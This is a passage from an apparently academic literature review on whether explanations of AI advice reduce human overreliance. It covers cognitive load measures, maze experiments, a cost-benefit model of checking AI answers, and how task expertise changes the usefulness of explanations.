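| What change would alter the result | 5 | 65% | 50 seconds |
| Similar X-rays | 4 | 68% | 60 seconds |
| Why the model did not give the other answer | 3 | 81% | 39 seconds |
| Why the model gave this answer | 2 | 87% | 35 seconds |

Every type of explanation made the task feel easier than having none, which is evidence against the idea that explanations generally add to people's load. But the rating covers the whole task of judging the X-ray, not just reading the explanation. Without help, the students did no better than guessing, and searching an unfamiliar image is hard work. The "why" explanation marked the area that influenced the model's output, so it could take some effort to read and still reduce the total by narrowing the search.

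People can also find a task easy because they have stopped checking. The model was correct on about 96% of its validation images, so a student who trusted the marked area without checking further would usually have done well. Herm notes that short times could reflect overreliance. The ratings and times don't show whether a student understood the image sooner or looked at it less. The students also had some medical training, so the results don't show how someone with none would have coped.

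Experienced clinicians showed no comparable drop in effort. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) asked 28 of them, mostly radiologists, to diagnose breast ultrasound images. The clinicians first worked without AI. The system then gave them only a diagnosis, then probabilities, then the probable location of the tumour, and finally areas of high and low confidence within that location. After each stage with AI, they answered two questions from the NASA-TLX on five-point scales.

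Mental demand hardly changed as the explanations became more detailed. It was 0.04 to 0.18 points lower than with the diagnosis alone, and none of the differences was significant. Stress rose by 0.39 points when the system began to show the tumour's location (p = 0.015), but fell back when the system added the confidence areas. With six comparisons, one such result could easily be due to chance. Every clinician also went through the stages in the same order, so practice could have hidden an increase in demand, and tiredness could have caused some of the stress.

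In this study, older clinicians reported less mental demand, and demand also differed by years of experience, which hints that experience reduces load. But the reported p-value for experience (0.0003) is too small for a comparison of 28 people with that test statistic, so the analysis appears to have counted each person's repeated ratings as if they came from different people. The ratings also cover the whole diagnosis, not just the explanation, and an experienced radiologist would presumably find an ultrasound image easier to read with or without an explanation.

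### Measuring spare attention

Giving people a second task alongside the main one can detect effort that they don't report. *Cognitive Load Measurement Methods for Usability Testing* distinguishes between using the second task to add load and using it to measure how much capacity the main task leaves. To measure spare capacity, the second task can be as simple as pressing a button when something vibrates. People should press more slowly when the main task occupies them more.

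*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 20 computer science students trying to understand short pieces of Java code. A small motor on the shoulder or arm vibrated every 3 to 5 seconds. Each student read three pieces of code with access to the chatbot Gemini and three without. After each piece, they took a short quiz without the chatbot.

Students' reaction times were 11.2% longer when they had the chatbot. The gap was 12.7% while they were reading and 6.9% during the quiz, when the chatbot was no longer available. The longer reaction times suggest more effort, but students' ratings on the NASA-TLX and on a single question about difficulty did not change significantly. Despite the study's title, students did not report that the work was easier with AI.

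White and colleagues conclude that people don't notice the extra load. They may be right, but the two measures were not equally precise, and the ratings could have missed a small increase in felt effort. The analysis used 8,048 reaction times but at most 120 ratings per questionnaire, since 20 students rated six tasks each. *What do subjective workload scales really measure?* (Matthews, De Winter and Hancock, 2019) treats disagreement between workload measures as a general problem, so there is no reason to assume that the reaction times are right and the ratings wrong.

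The extra 11.2% also can't be attributed to reading an explanation alone, because students had to decide what to ask, switch between two screens and compare the chatbot's answer with the code. White and colleagues excluded the periods when students were typing, which would have raised the figure to 13.5%, but planning a question takes attention before the typing starts. As *Development and Validation of Two Instruments* points out, a second task can't identify the type of load. Here it can't separate the difficulty of the code from the awkwardness of using a chatbot on another screen. The second task also interrupts people and adds some load.

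Greater load may be a good sign, since White and colleagues acknowledge that it can reflect engagement. Some students said they had checked the chatbot's explanation against the code, but about a quarter described letting its explanations replace their own reading. Average quiz scores were almost the same with and without AI (3.22 and 3.23 out of 4), but at least half of the quizzes earned full marks, so extra effort had little room to raise them.

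Esmaeili Bijarsari (2021), in *A Current View on Dual-Task Paradigms and Their Limitations*, notes that second tasks, unlike ratings given afterwards, track load continuously, but that learning researchers rarely use the same task in the same way. White and colleagues avoided part of that problem by following an international standard developed for research on drivers.

The study also tested whether the increase in reaction times depended on experience with Java, and found no sign that it did (p = 0.83). Java experience is task expertise here, so this is one of the few direct tests of whether AI help takes more effort for people who know less about a task. But only one of the 20 students had less than a year's experience, and only three had five years or more. All of them had passed or were taking a Java course, and the code used only what those courses covered, so the test could not have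 detected a difference between people who can read code and people who can't.

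## Why would someone skip an explanation that is hard to read?

Someone who could follow a demanding explanation may still decide that it isn't worth the effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe a person choosing whether to accept the AI's advice, check it, or do the task herself. Mostly without noticing, she weighs the time and effort each option takes against its benefits, such as money or professional success, and picks the one that seems most worthwhile. On this account, people overrely on an AI because accepting its advice often seems the most worthwhile option, so changing the time, effort, or benefits involved should change how often they overrely.

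### A worked example

A simple formula can illustrate the account, although Vasconcelos and colleagues don't use one themselves. Checking the advice pays when

(accuracy after checking − accuracy of accepting) × reward > effort of checking

Suppose a forester and a lay user each earn $1 for every patch of forest they classify correctly. The AI is right 80% of the time, so accepting its advice earns an average of 80 cents per patch and takes almost no effort. The table adds invented values for the other options, with effort measured as the smallest payment the person would accept to do the work.

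| | Forester | Lay user |
|---|---|---|
| **Accept the advice** | 80 cents | 80 cents |
| **Check it with the chart** | 92% right, minus 4 cents of effort = 88 cents | 82% right, minus 10 cents of effort = 72 cents |
| **Decide without the AI** | 90% right, minus 15 cents of effort = 75 cents | 50% right, minus 5 cents of effort = 45 cents |

Checking gains the forester 12 cents for 4 cents of effort, so the forester has a reason to read the chart. The lay user would spend 10 cents of effort to gain only 2 cents, and so has no reason to read it.

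Effort is only part of the lay user's problem. Even if she found the chart as easy to read as the forester does, checking it would take 4 cents' worth of effort and gain her 2 cents. Checking would be worthwhile only if the effort fell below 2 cents or the reward rose above $5. If the chart didn't improve her accuracy at all, no reward would make checking worthwhile. *Explanations are a Means to an End* makes the related argument that people who change their decisions only on evidence they can interpret for themselves need some prior information to benefit from an explanation.

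AI advice can make decisions worse even when people choose sensibly. In the same example, the forester is right 90% of the time when she has no AI and decides for herself. If she gets the AI's answer without a chart, accepting it is worth 80 cents to her and deciding for herself only 75, so she accepts it and is right 80% of the time. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026), a theoretical analysis, finds that advice can worsen decisions in this way when gathering one's own information takes effort.

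Real people don't know these values. A lay user has to guess how useful the chart will be before she reads it, and a bad guess could lead her to skip a helpful explanation or study a useless one.

### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with 731 people on Prolific, who had to pick which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone in pilot studies (83.5%). Participants practised with feedback, then did the main test without feedback and without being told how accurate the AI was. The main measure was overreliance, the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accepted.

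The first study (340 people) varied the difficulty of the mazes, which were 10, 25 or 50 squares wide. Half the participants saw only the suggested exit. The other half also saw a highlighted path to it, which went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *When Do XAI Methods Work?*, an earlier paper on the same experiment, give statistical coefficients that imply roughly these rates of overreliance for a typical participant and maze:

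| Maze | Suggestion only | With highlighted path |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy (10 × 10)** | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| **Medium (25 × 25)** | 20% | 9% |
| **Hard (50 × 50)** | 67% | 27% |

The drop in accepted wrong answers was statistically clear only for hard mazes. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that the path made no difference on easy mazes because it saved people so little work. A simpler reason is that almost nobody accepted wrong answers on easy mazes, so there was little to reduce. For medium mazes, the data are compatible with no effect or with one as large as on hard mazes. The study therefore shows that the path helped with hard mazes, but not that it helped more as mazes got harder.

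In the second study, Vasconcelos and colleagues made the explanation harder to use. They gave another 170 people the AI's route in words ("left, up, right" and so on), which they had to trace on the maze themselves, and compared them with the people who had seen highlighted paths in the first study. On both medium and hard mazes, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were about five times as high with written directions as with a highlighted path. For hard mazes, that implies overreliance of roughly 65% with written directions, compared with 27% with a highlighted path.

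The written directions had no measurable benefit over the AI's suggestion alone at any maze size, even though anyone who traced them to the end would have found every one of the AI's mistakes. The result doesn't show whether people skipped the directions or started tracing them and lost their place. The comparison is also weaker than one that assigned everyone at random, because it involves people recruited at different times.

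In the third study, Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to make the AI's mistakes on hard mazes obvious. For 16 new participants, the highlighted path stopped when it hit a wall, and for another 15 it continued in blue. Nobody in the blue group accepted a wrong answer. Stopping the path at the wall led to less overreliance than written directions or a suggestion with no explanation, but not clearly less than ordinary highlighting.

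Participants could learn during practice that the blue path meant the AI was wrong, without looking at the walls, so the path works more like an alarm than an explanation. An AI that could mark its own mistakes so reliably could also correct them. The zero result comes from only 15 people, who probably saw three wrong answers each.

In the fourth study, 114 people each earned a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the test and 50 cents in the other. With the smaller bonus, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were about 2.5 times as high. Someone who accepted half of the wrong answers when the bonus was 1 cent would accept about 28% of them when it was 50 cents.

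This study nearly tests the last link in the common account, because it changed the reward while people's knowledge stayed the same. But only half the participants had a highlighted path, and the bonus analysis combines both halves. Those without one could avoid wrong answers only by working through the maze. The result therefore shows that money made people more careful, but it doesn't show that they used the explanation more.

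The fifth study (76 people) measured how much people valued an explanation. It adapted a method from *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?* (Westbrook, Kester and Braver, 2013), which measured how much money people would give up to avoid mental effort. Participants chose between doing a maze with only a suggestion to earn 100 credits and doing it with an explanation to earn less, starting at 50. The lower amount changed after each of five choices to find where the person had no preference between the two options. If that amount was 75 credits, the explanation was worth 25 credits to that person.

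According to the figures in *When Do XAI Methods Work?*, people valued a highlighted path at about 25 credits on average on medium mazes, and written directions at about 7. On those mazes, 100 credits were worth 10 cents, so people gave up about two and a half cents for a highlighted path and less than a cent for written directions. A separate group valued highlighted paths at about 27 credits on medium mazes and 10 on easy ones.

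The published formula for adjusting the offer doesn't work as described. Someone who takes the explanation at 50 credits next gets an offer of 25. If she takes that too, the offer rises to 37.5 when it should fall. If the experiment used this formula, it could not have recorded any value above about 67 credits, and would have underestimated how much explanations were worth to the participants who valued them most.

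### Easy to read and easy to check

A highlighted path through a maze is easy to read and lets people check whether the answer is right. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they make the answer easy to verify. They compare the maze to a class of computer science problems whose solutions can take extremely long to find but are quick to check.

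Fok and Weld list 29 tests of AI explanations. In five of them, explanations helped people and AI together do better than either did alone, and these were the only five in which Fok and Weld judged that the explanation let people verify the answer. In three others, the team also beat both, but did so even without explanations. The match is striking, but Fok and Weld apparently knew the results when they made these judgements. Judges who didn't know the results would provide a stronger test.

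The same kind of explanation can let a reader verify one answer but not another. If an AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that says so, the reader can confirm the answer at a glance. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI calls a film review positive and highlights its enthusiastic opening, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. The highlighted words are just as easy to read, but they don't show whether the answer is right.

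The forest chart is more like the film review. A forester might notice an obvious mistake in it, but the bars can look sensible when the answer is wrong or odd when it is right. The 92% accuracy in the worked example may therefore be too high. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos says that developers have few techniques for producing explanations that are much easier to verify than the task is to do.

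Verification also depends on the reader, who, as Fok and Weld point out, needs to know enough about the task to recognise a solution. Checking a path through a maze only requires knowing that it can't cross a wall, but checking a prostate scan requires knowing where the prostate is and that dark areas can indicate a tumour. Task expertise therefore matters in the cost-benefit account, since an explanation that a radiologist can check in seconds may be impossible for a patient to check.

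People may not accept an answer they can't easily check. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) tested two aids for checking AI answers against documents: retrieved passages and explanations written by a language model. Both helped people judge answers more efficiently and no less accurately. People accepted more answers with the explanations, and fewer with the passages, than with the document alone.

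The researchers suggest that people may have accepted some answers to avoid the effort of checking them. They also speculate that people leaned towards rejecting an answer when the supporting information was insufficient. Both reactions fit the cost-benefit account, but researchers can use it to predict which one will occur only if they know what people do by default.

### Dislike of effort and trust in the AI's record

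People might also skip explanations because they find thinking unpleasant, regardless of the benefit. In *Forced choices reveal a trade-off between cognitive effort and physical pain*, participants chose between a memory task and painful heat. The hardest version of the task required them to compare each item with the one four steps earlier. When the alternative to this version was pain set at 80 on a scale of 100, they chose the pain about 28% of the time.

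David, Vassena and Bijleveld (2024), in *The Unpleasantness of Thinking*, combined 170 studies to test whether mental effort generally feels bad. Tasks that people rated as more effortful on the NASA-TLX were also more frustrating, with an association of 0.85. Grund, Roelle and Schmid, in *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?*, argue that this does not yet show that effort is unpleasant in itself. For example, people probably make more mistakes on harder tasks, and the mistakes could cause the frustration.

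People who dislike effort don't always avoid it. In the pain experiment, participants chose the memory task more often as the heat became more painful. *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice* found that most people preferred the easier of two tasks, but some occasionally chose the harder one, especially for a higher reward. In *Dissociations between data-driven and goal-driven effort reports*, effort was associated with negative feelings when the task demanded it and with positive feelings when people chose to make it. People may therefore mind reading an explanation less if they have asked for it.

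A dislike of effort helps explain why people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, so it is part of the cost-benefit account as much as a rival to it. On its own, it doesn't explain why a larger bonus reduced overreliance. It also doesn't explain why experts and lay users would behave differently, unless lay users have to work harder to read the same explanation.

Vasconcelos and colleagues also measured need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys thinking, and expected the effect of the highlighted path to depend on it. They found no such difference on hard mazes. On medium mazes, an exploratory analysis suggested that the path had less effect on people who enjoy thinking more.

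A second rival account is that people follow a rule of thumb about the AI's competence. If it has usually been right, they accept its advice without studying the case in front of them. Fok and Weld argue that this can be appropriate. Someone who is right 60% of the time would do well to defer to an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. But a person who always defers can't be more accurate than the AI.

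The second maze study provides the best evidence against this account. The AI was equally accurate whether people saw written directions or a highlighted path, so people who judged it only by its record would have overrelied on it equally in both groups, but the two groups differed greatly. If people had taken any explanation as a sign of competence, the written directions should also have led to more overreliance than a suggestion with no explanation, and Vasconcelos and colleagues found no sign of that. A fixed rule also wouldn't explain the effect of the bonus.

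Other results fit both accounts. People accepted more wrong answers as the mazes got harder, perhaps because checking took more effort, or perhaps because they sensibly trusted the AI more when they were less likely to find the exit themselves. People may also follow a rule of thumb until something looks wrong. Someone could notice a path running through a wall without having decided to check the answer, so the benefit of highlighting doesn't prove that people were weighing the effort of checking against its benefit.

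### From mazes to tasks that need knowledge

Vasconcelos and colleagues chose mazes partly because they need no domain knowledge, so the effort of checking could change while everyone's knowledge stayed the same. For the same reason, the studies can't show that people with less expertise find an explanation harder or get less out of it. The written directions were hard because of their format, and highlighting the path fixed that, but a better format can't make up for a lack of knowledge about forests.

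An experiment with a less clear-cut task found the opposite pattern. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, asked 200 people to read short biographies and choose each person's profession from five options. An AI suggested an answer, and about half the participants also saw which words had influenced it most. The researchers scored difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI:

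difficulty = 1 − (share choosing the most common answer − 0.2) / 0.8

If everyone chooses "surgeon", the difficulty is 0. If 60% do, it is 0.5, and if the answers are evenly spread over the five professions, it is 1.

People accepted fewer wrong suggestions on easy biographies when they saw the highlighted words. This benefit shrank as difficulty rose (p = 0.039 for the interaction), and the words may have increased overreliance on the hardest biographies. The finding comes from only 14 biographies. Zhang and colleagues also measured how much the AI had changed people's answers from what they would have chosen alone, and found no significant difference at any level of difficulty between people who saw the highlighted words and people who didn't.

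The two experiments used different kinds of difficulty. A hard maze takes longer to solve, but it has one right answer that anyone can confirm with enough patience. A hard biography fits several professions, though it takes no longer to read than an easy one. In the formula's terms, checking a highlighted path still leads to high accuracy in a hard maze, while checking an ambiguous biography gains the reader little. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people who are unsure of the answer have nothing to compare the AI's answer with.

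A lay user looking at the forest chart is probably closer to the reader of an ambiguous biography, since she can't work out whether spruce grows at 3,200 metres just by being patient. The comparison isn't exact, because a hard biography is ambiguous for most readers, whereas the forest example may be perfectly clear to a forester. Experiments that vary people's familiarity with the task provide more direct evidence.

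Vasconcelos and colleagues turned to mazes after trying a reading task. In two earlier studies, people answered questions about one or five paragraphs of Wikipedia, and some of them saw the AI's answer highlighted in the text. The effects did not appear to be large, and the researchers stopped both studies early. They suspect that five paragraphs were not hard enough, because people could skim for key words. In one study, at least 7 of the 17 people given five paragraphs without highlighting said they had skimmed, scanned or searched the text.

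This is reasonable, but it means the clearest support for the cost-benefit account comes from a task chosen after another had failed to show the effect. The account can also explain almost any failure afterwards, by assuming that the AI's explanation didn't save enough effort. To rule that out, researchers would have to first measure the effort of doing the task and of checking the explanation, and then predict who will check.

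Experts can also find an explanation too demanding. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study of clinicians who did not have time for feature-based explanations of predictions about individual patients. They asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated, which would let them judge it by its record.

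## Do explanations help less on tasks people know little about?

Researchers can study the effect of knowledge without recruiting experts by giving lay users from one population a task they know something about and a task they don't. The participants have much the same AI background and reasons for taking part, but the tasks usually differ in more than familiarity.

### Reoffending and forests

Wang and Yin compared the forest cover predictions described earlier with predictions of whether defendants would reoffend within two years. The forest task had 561 participants and the reoffending task had 782. Each participant judged 32 cases and saw either one of the four types of explanation or none. The AI's confidence was high in some cases and low in others.

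Wang and Yin thought an explanation should help people understand the model, recognise when its predictions are uncertain, and trust it to the right degree. They measured understanding with test questions at the end and by asking people how well they thought they understood the model. They separated appropriate trust from overtrust and undertrust, which roughly match overreliance and underreliance.

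On the forest task, many of the explanations achieved none of the three aims. On the reoffending task, feature contribution charts like the one in the spruce example achieved more of them. According to Zhang and colleagues, the charts led to more appropriate reliance on the reoffending task but not on the forest task.

Familiarity with a task did not make every explanation useful, though. Counterfactuals did not seem to improve trust even when the task was predicting reoffending, although Wang and Yin note that people consider them close to the way humans explain decisions.

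*Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, a longer version of the study, covers three experiments and AI models of different complexity. Many explanations still achieved none of the aims on the unfamiliar task. Contribution charts still did better on the familiar task, even with a complex model.

The forest task had fewer participants. If the groups were equal in size, about 156 people saw each type of explanation in the reoffending task and about 112 in the forest task. The margin of error would then be nearly a fifth wider for forests, so Wang and Yin were somewhat more likely to miss a small benefit there. I expect this to explain an occasional missing benefit but not the whole pattern.

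The bigger problem is that the tasks differ in more than how much people know about them. A chart about a defendant might have a bar for age, which most people can roughly interpret, while the forest chart has a bar for a numbered soil type. People may also care more about crime than about trees, and the AI's mistakes may be easier to spot on one task than on the other. Any of these differences could make explanations help more on one task, even if people knew the same amount about both.

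### Feeling familiar with a task

Other researchers treat predicting reoffending as the task lay people are weak at. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) compared it with guessing someone's profession from a short biography. They call predicting reoffending challenging because the right answer depends on later events, people are far from perfect at predicting those events, and an AI may rely on patterns that people find counterintuitive. They describe the biography task as substantially easier and suggest people may have more intuitions about it.

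Wang and Yin treat reoffending as the high-knowledge task, while Liu and colleagues treat it as the low-knowledge task compared with biographies. Both descriptions can be right because they refer to different things. Wang and Yin's participants felt that they knew more about reoffending than about forest cover, but they may not have been able to predict either. Liu and colleagues were thinking about how well people can do the task.

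In the common account, what a lay user thinks she knows should affect how useful she expects an explanation to be, and so whether she bothers to read it. Whether reading it improves her decision should depend on her actual knowledge. Someone with firm but mistaken views about crime might study the chart carefully and become worse at spotting the AI's errors.

Liu and colleagues found signs of this problem. Some of their participants could change the facts of a case and watch the AI's prediction change. In the reoffending tasks, people with these interactive explanations emphasized age, race and other demographic details more, and less often identified the features that mattered most in the AI's calculation. They also made more mistakes when they disagreed with the AI. They were more likely than other participants to find the AI's help useful, but the interactive explanations did not improve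 performance. Liu and colleagues suggest that such explanations may reinforce people's existing biases.

A study of expertise therefore needs to measure perceived knowledge and actual skill separately. Wang and Yin's design would allow this, because each participant made a prediction before seeing the AI's. A researcher could measure skill by the accuracy of those first predictions, then check whether explanations helped the people who were good at the task or the people who felt they knew about it.

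### Numerals that people can't read

Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, compared two tasks that differ much less. They showed 96 English speakers handwritten digits that an AI had tried to read. Half were ordinary Arabic numerals, and half were numerals in Kannada, a language of southern India. As an explanation, each digit came with three similar images from the training data, the ones that had most influenced the AI's reading. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the AI was right and how helpful the explanation was.

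The same people judged both sets of numerals, some starting with Arabic and others with Kannada. Ford and Keane matched the images in the two sets for how far they departed from a typical example. Before each set, participants saw a labelled, typical example of every numeral, so they could compare shapes in both scripts. But they had little idea how much a Kannada numeral can vary before it becomes a different one, whereas readers of Arabic numerals know that a 2 can have a loop without being an 8.

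| | Arabic numerals | Kannada numerals |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct readings that people accepted** | Almost 100% | 90% |
| **Wrong readings that people spotted** | 77% | 43% |
| **Average time when the AI was right** | 11.5 seconds | 13.3 seconds |
| **Average time when the AI was wrong** | 15.4 seconds | 15.4 seconds |
| **Helpfulness when the AI was right** | 4.8 out of 5 | 4.4 out of 5 |
| **Helpfulness when the AI was wrong** | 3.5 out of 5 | 3.7 out of 5 |

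Unfamiliarity mainly hurt people's ability to catch errors. Ford and Keane's percentages seem to leave out people who chose the middle of the scale, because 96 people rating 12 correct readings per script should give 1,152 ratings, but they count 1,144 for Arabic numerals and 1,097 for Kannada. If Ford and Keane handled the wrong readings the same way, people who didn't choose the middle accepted 57% of the errors in Kannada and 23% in Arabic numerals. People still accepted correct Kannada readings much more often than wrong ones, so they weren't simply guessing.

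Participants rated the explanations for Kannada errors above the midpoint of the helpfulness scale, even though they missed most of those errors. Ford and Keane think helpfulness ratings may mostly reflect how easy the task felt. That would also explain why people gave their highest ratings to explanations of Arabic numerals that the AI had read correctly, where they hardly needed help.

Ford and Keane conclude that the explanations did not help people identify errors in Kannada, the unfamiliar script, but the experiment had no group without explanations for comparison. People who can read a script will catch more errors in it with or without explanations. The 43% rate for Kannada would look the same whether the similar images had raised it from 30% or lowered it from 50%.

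Ford and Keane describe earlier work in which Kenny and colleagues showed people Arabic numerals, the familiar script, with and without this type of explanation. The explanations made the AI's errors seem less wrong, although people still recognised them as errors. If similar images do some harm even to people who know the script, the gap between 77% and 43% can't be how much help people lose by not knowing it.

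Similar cases did help with another task that probably few people know well. *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* tested explanations on 501 people who used an AI's advice to make decisions about picking mushrooms. It compared similar cases, maps of the image areas that influenced the AI's advice, and the concepts the AI had detected. Similar cases improved decisions the most, though the effects varied by mushroom. Explanations seemed to work best when they gave people a reason to doubt wrong advice or trust correct advice.

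Such examples may teach a lay user something about mushrooms as well as about the AI. If the AI names an edible species but the photographs beside its answer look nothing like her mushroom, she can see the mismatch without training. The Kannada errors were probably harder to spot because many of the wrong numerals closely resembled the right ones.

### Easy and hard cases within one task

Zhang and colleagues kept the task the same, but the biographies varied in how clearly they pointed to one profession. They measured difficulty by how much people without AI disagreed about the answer. The biographies came from the same dataset as Liu and colleagues' and covered the same five professions. All the participants had roughly the same relevant background: they had a degree and lived in the US, the UK or Canada, so that they would know the academic system the biographies referred to.

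Zhang and colleagues' coefficients give a rough size for the earlier finding that highlighted words reduced overreliance on easy biographies but helped less as difficulty rose. On the easiest biography (difficulty 0.1), the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about 2.4 times as high without the highlighted words. The odds were equal at a difficulty of about 0.5. On the hardest biography (0.66), they were about 1.4 times as high with the highlighted words.

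The estimate for the hardest biographies is uncertain because difficulties were concentrated between 0.4 and 0.5. Zhang and colleagues also measured how often people chose the correct profession when the AI was wrong. The benefit of highlighting again seemed to shrink with difficulty, but this time the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.118). The two measures can differ because someone who rejects the AI's wrong answer still has four others to choose from, only one of which is correct.

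As Zhang and colleagues note, difficulty isn't the same as a lack of task expertise, because a task can be easy or hard regardless of how much a person knows about it. Their measure is also closer to how much people agree than to how much they know, since it counts a biography as easy even if most people agree on the wrong profession. In such a case, people may reject the AI because it contradicts a common mistake.

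### Claims that people hadn't heard before

One recent result suggests the opposite. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people on Prolific to judge an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. The AI called each claim true or false, gave a certainty score, and was wrong about half of them. Participants could click to read the two documents behind each verdict, then chose either to use the AI's prediction or to do more research.

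About a third of the participants saw an explanation of the verdict that quoted or summarised the documents in two or three numbered points. Another third saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain. The rest, in the no-explanation condition, saw only one sentence repeating the verdict and the score.

Asked afterwards how familiar each claim had been, people said they had never come across it in 58% of cases. For these claims, people who saw verdict explanations rated their usefulness 5.24 out of 7, and people without a real explanation rated their single sentence 4.60 (p = 0.016 for the comparison of all three groups). For claims that people knew something about, the ratings were 5.04 and 4.83, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

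If people find explanations less worthwhile when they know less, the benefit should have been larger for familiar claims. Instead, Warren and colleagues found a difference that was reliable only for unfamiliar claims. This is weak counterevidence, because it does not show that the size of the difference depended on familiarity. They report the result in an appendix and conclude overall that familiarity did not affect the findings.

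Familiarity with a claim also has little to do with expertise in its subject. An engineer who builds wind turbines but had never seen the windmill claim would count as having no knowledge of it, while someone who had seen it several times on social media would count as having some.

And the ratings did not lead to better decisions. Across all the claims, people with verdict explanations used the AI's prediction 76% of the time when it was right and 39% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 73% and 36% for people without explanations. The differences between groups were not significant. Verdict explanations may have made people feel better informed without helping them tell which verdicts to use.

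People's reports of what they used may also be unreliable. In the group without real explanations, participants said the AI's explanation had informed 34% of their decisions, although it only repeated the verdict and the score. Some of them presumably meant the verdict itself. The figure was about 60% in the other two groups, probably in part because some participants there made the same mistake.

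The clicks are more informative. Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim and only three never opened any, so lay users can be quite willing to look at supporting material on a subject they don't know. But the documents were in the same window as the verdict, so opening one took only a click. Participants were also paid and had up to five minutes per claim, which gave them little reason not to click, and opening a document doesn't show that someone read it.

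Without an explanation, 83% of people opened every document, compared with 55% of those who saw uncertainty explanations and 57% of those who saw verdict explanations. Warren and colleagues suggest that people could often make a judgement from the explanation alone. If so, they were using explanations in place of the evidence, which is risky when the AI has misread its sources.

In an early trial of the same task, people dismissed the AI for a different reason. Warren and colleagues first asked people whether each claim was true and gave them as long as they liked. After three sessions, they noticed that people often read the documents and ignored the AI's verdict and explanation. They changed the question to whether to use the AI's prediction and added the time limit, and two further participants paid more attention to the AI. The people in the early sessions had a better source in the documents,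 and they weren't avoiding effort, since reading the documents was probably more work.

### Ignored or unhelpful

Wang and Yin's forest results don't show whether people ignored the explanations or studied them and learned nothing useful. Their test of understanding doesn't show this either, since a person may fail a question about the model because she skipped the chart or because it confused her.

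Ford and Keane's timings give no sign that people gave up on the unfamiliar script. People spent longer on Kannada numerals than on Arabic ones when the AI was right, and equally long when it was wrong. Ford and Keane write that people accepted the Kannada errors quickly, but people spent an average of 15.4 seconds on them, no less than on any other kind of item in the experiment. They also spent about 2 seconds longer on the Kannada errors than on correct readings, so they may have sensed that something was wrong without being able to say what. The times cover the whole page, including both ratings, so some people may still have ignored the three similar images.

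On hard biographies, people most likely saw the highlighted words but couldn't use them to tell whether the AI was wrong. The highlighting would have been difficult to ignore because it was in text that people had to read anyway. It made a difference on easy biographies, so people were paying attention to it there, and they couldn't know that a biography was hard before reading it.

This matters for the common account because highlighted words take little effort to read, so their explanation load was probably low even on the hard biographies, where they stopped helping. Knowing too little to judge an answer can therefore make an explanation useless even when it is easy to read. This supports the claim that people with less knowledge gain less from an explanation, but it doesn't show whether they also find it harder to read and skip it for that reason.

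To separate the effects of knowledge and explanation load, a researcher would need to vary both in the same experiment. For example, she could teach half of the lay users which trees grow at which elevations in Colorado. Half of each group would then see a clear version of the chart, and the other half would see the same information in a more awkward layout. She would also have to check who had read the chart, perhaps with a hidden instruction like the one Spillner and colleagues used, but placed in a hard case.

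If people skip explanations because they take too much effort to read, those who haven't been taught the task should read a clear chart much more than an awkward one with the same content, and teaching them should narrow that gap. If they skip the chart because they expect nothing from it, they should mostly ignore both versions, and teaching should make them read both more. Wang and Yin, Ford and Keane, and Zhang and colleagues each varied familiarity or difficulty, but none varied how hard the explanation was to read while keeping its content the same.

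Dikmen and Burns tried something close to the teaching half of this design, in a study that Ford and Keane summarise. Lay participants made investments with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some also received domain information on why a given factor should influence the decision. These participants made fewer risky investments, sometimes against the AI's advice, and reported trusting it less.

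That is encouraging, since a little knowledge seems to have given people grounds to disagree with the AI. But making fewer risky investments isn't necessarily better, because a lender who turns down every risk also misses good investments. The participants who were given the extra information also had more to read.

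## How do experts and non-experts respond to the same explanation?

Wang and Yin compared two tasks that differed in many ways besides familiarity. Researchers can avoid that problem by giving experts and non-experts the same task and the same explanation. But they can't randomly assign expertise, so the experts may also be older or more confident than the non-experts, or have a different AI background.

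### Guidance that gets in the way

Education researchers have studied the expertise reversal effect since the mid-1990s. Support that helps novices can become redundant or even harmful as they learn more about a subject.

Kalyuga (2007), in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, explains this difference in terms of working memory. Without guidance, novices have to search for a solution by trial and error, which can overload working memory. Guidance helps by supplying the knowledge they lack. But people who already know what to do have to reconcile detailed guidance with their own knowledge, which also takes up working memory. For example, text placed inside a diagram can save a novice from matching words to parts of the picture, while a more advanced learner may do better with no text.

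In one experiment, students took coordinate geometry tests before and after instruction. He-Yueya, Goodman and Brunskill (2024), in *Evaluating and Optimizing Educational Content with Large Language Model Judgments*, describe it as a replication of the effect, meaning that the better kind of instruction depended on how much the students already knew. Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* discusses Tetzlaff and colleagues' 2025 meta-analysis of the effect, which covered 60 studies and almost 6,000 learners.

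If the effect carries over to AI advice, novices need more support than experts, so a lay user has more reason than a forester to read the explanation. On the common account, she has less reason. Both could be right, because novices may need more help than experts and still be unable to use an AI explanation. The explanation may be poor guidance. A lesson tells a student how to solve the problem, but the forest chart only tells the lay user what counted in the model. The explanation may also be too demanding, since Kalyuga notes that a load that knowledgeable people can manage may overwhelm novices.

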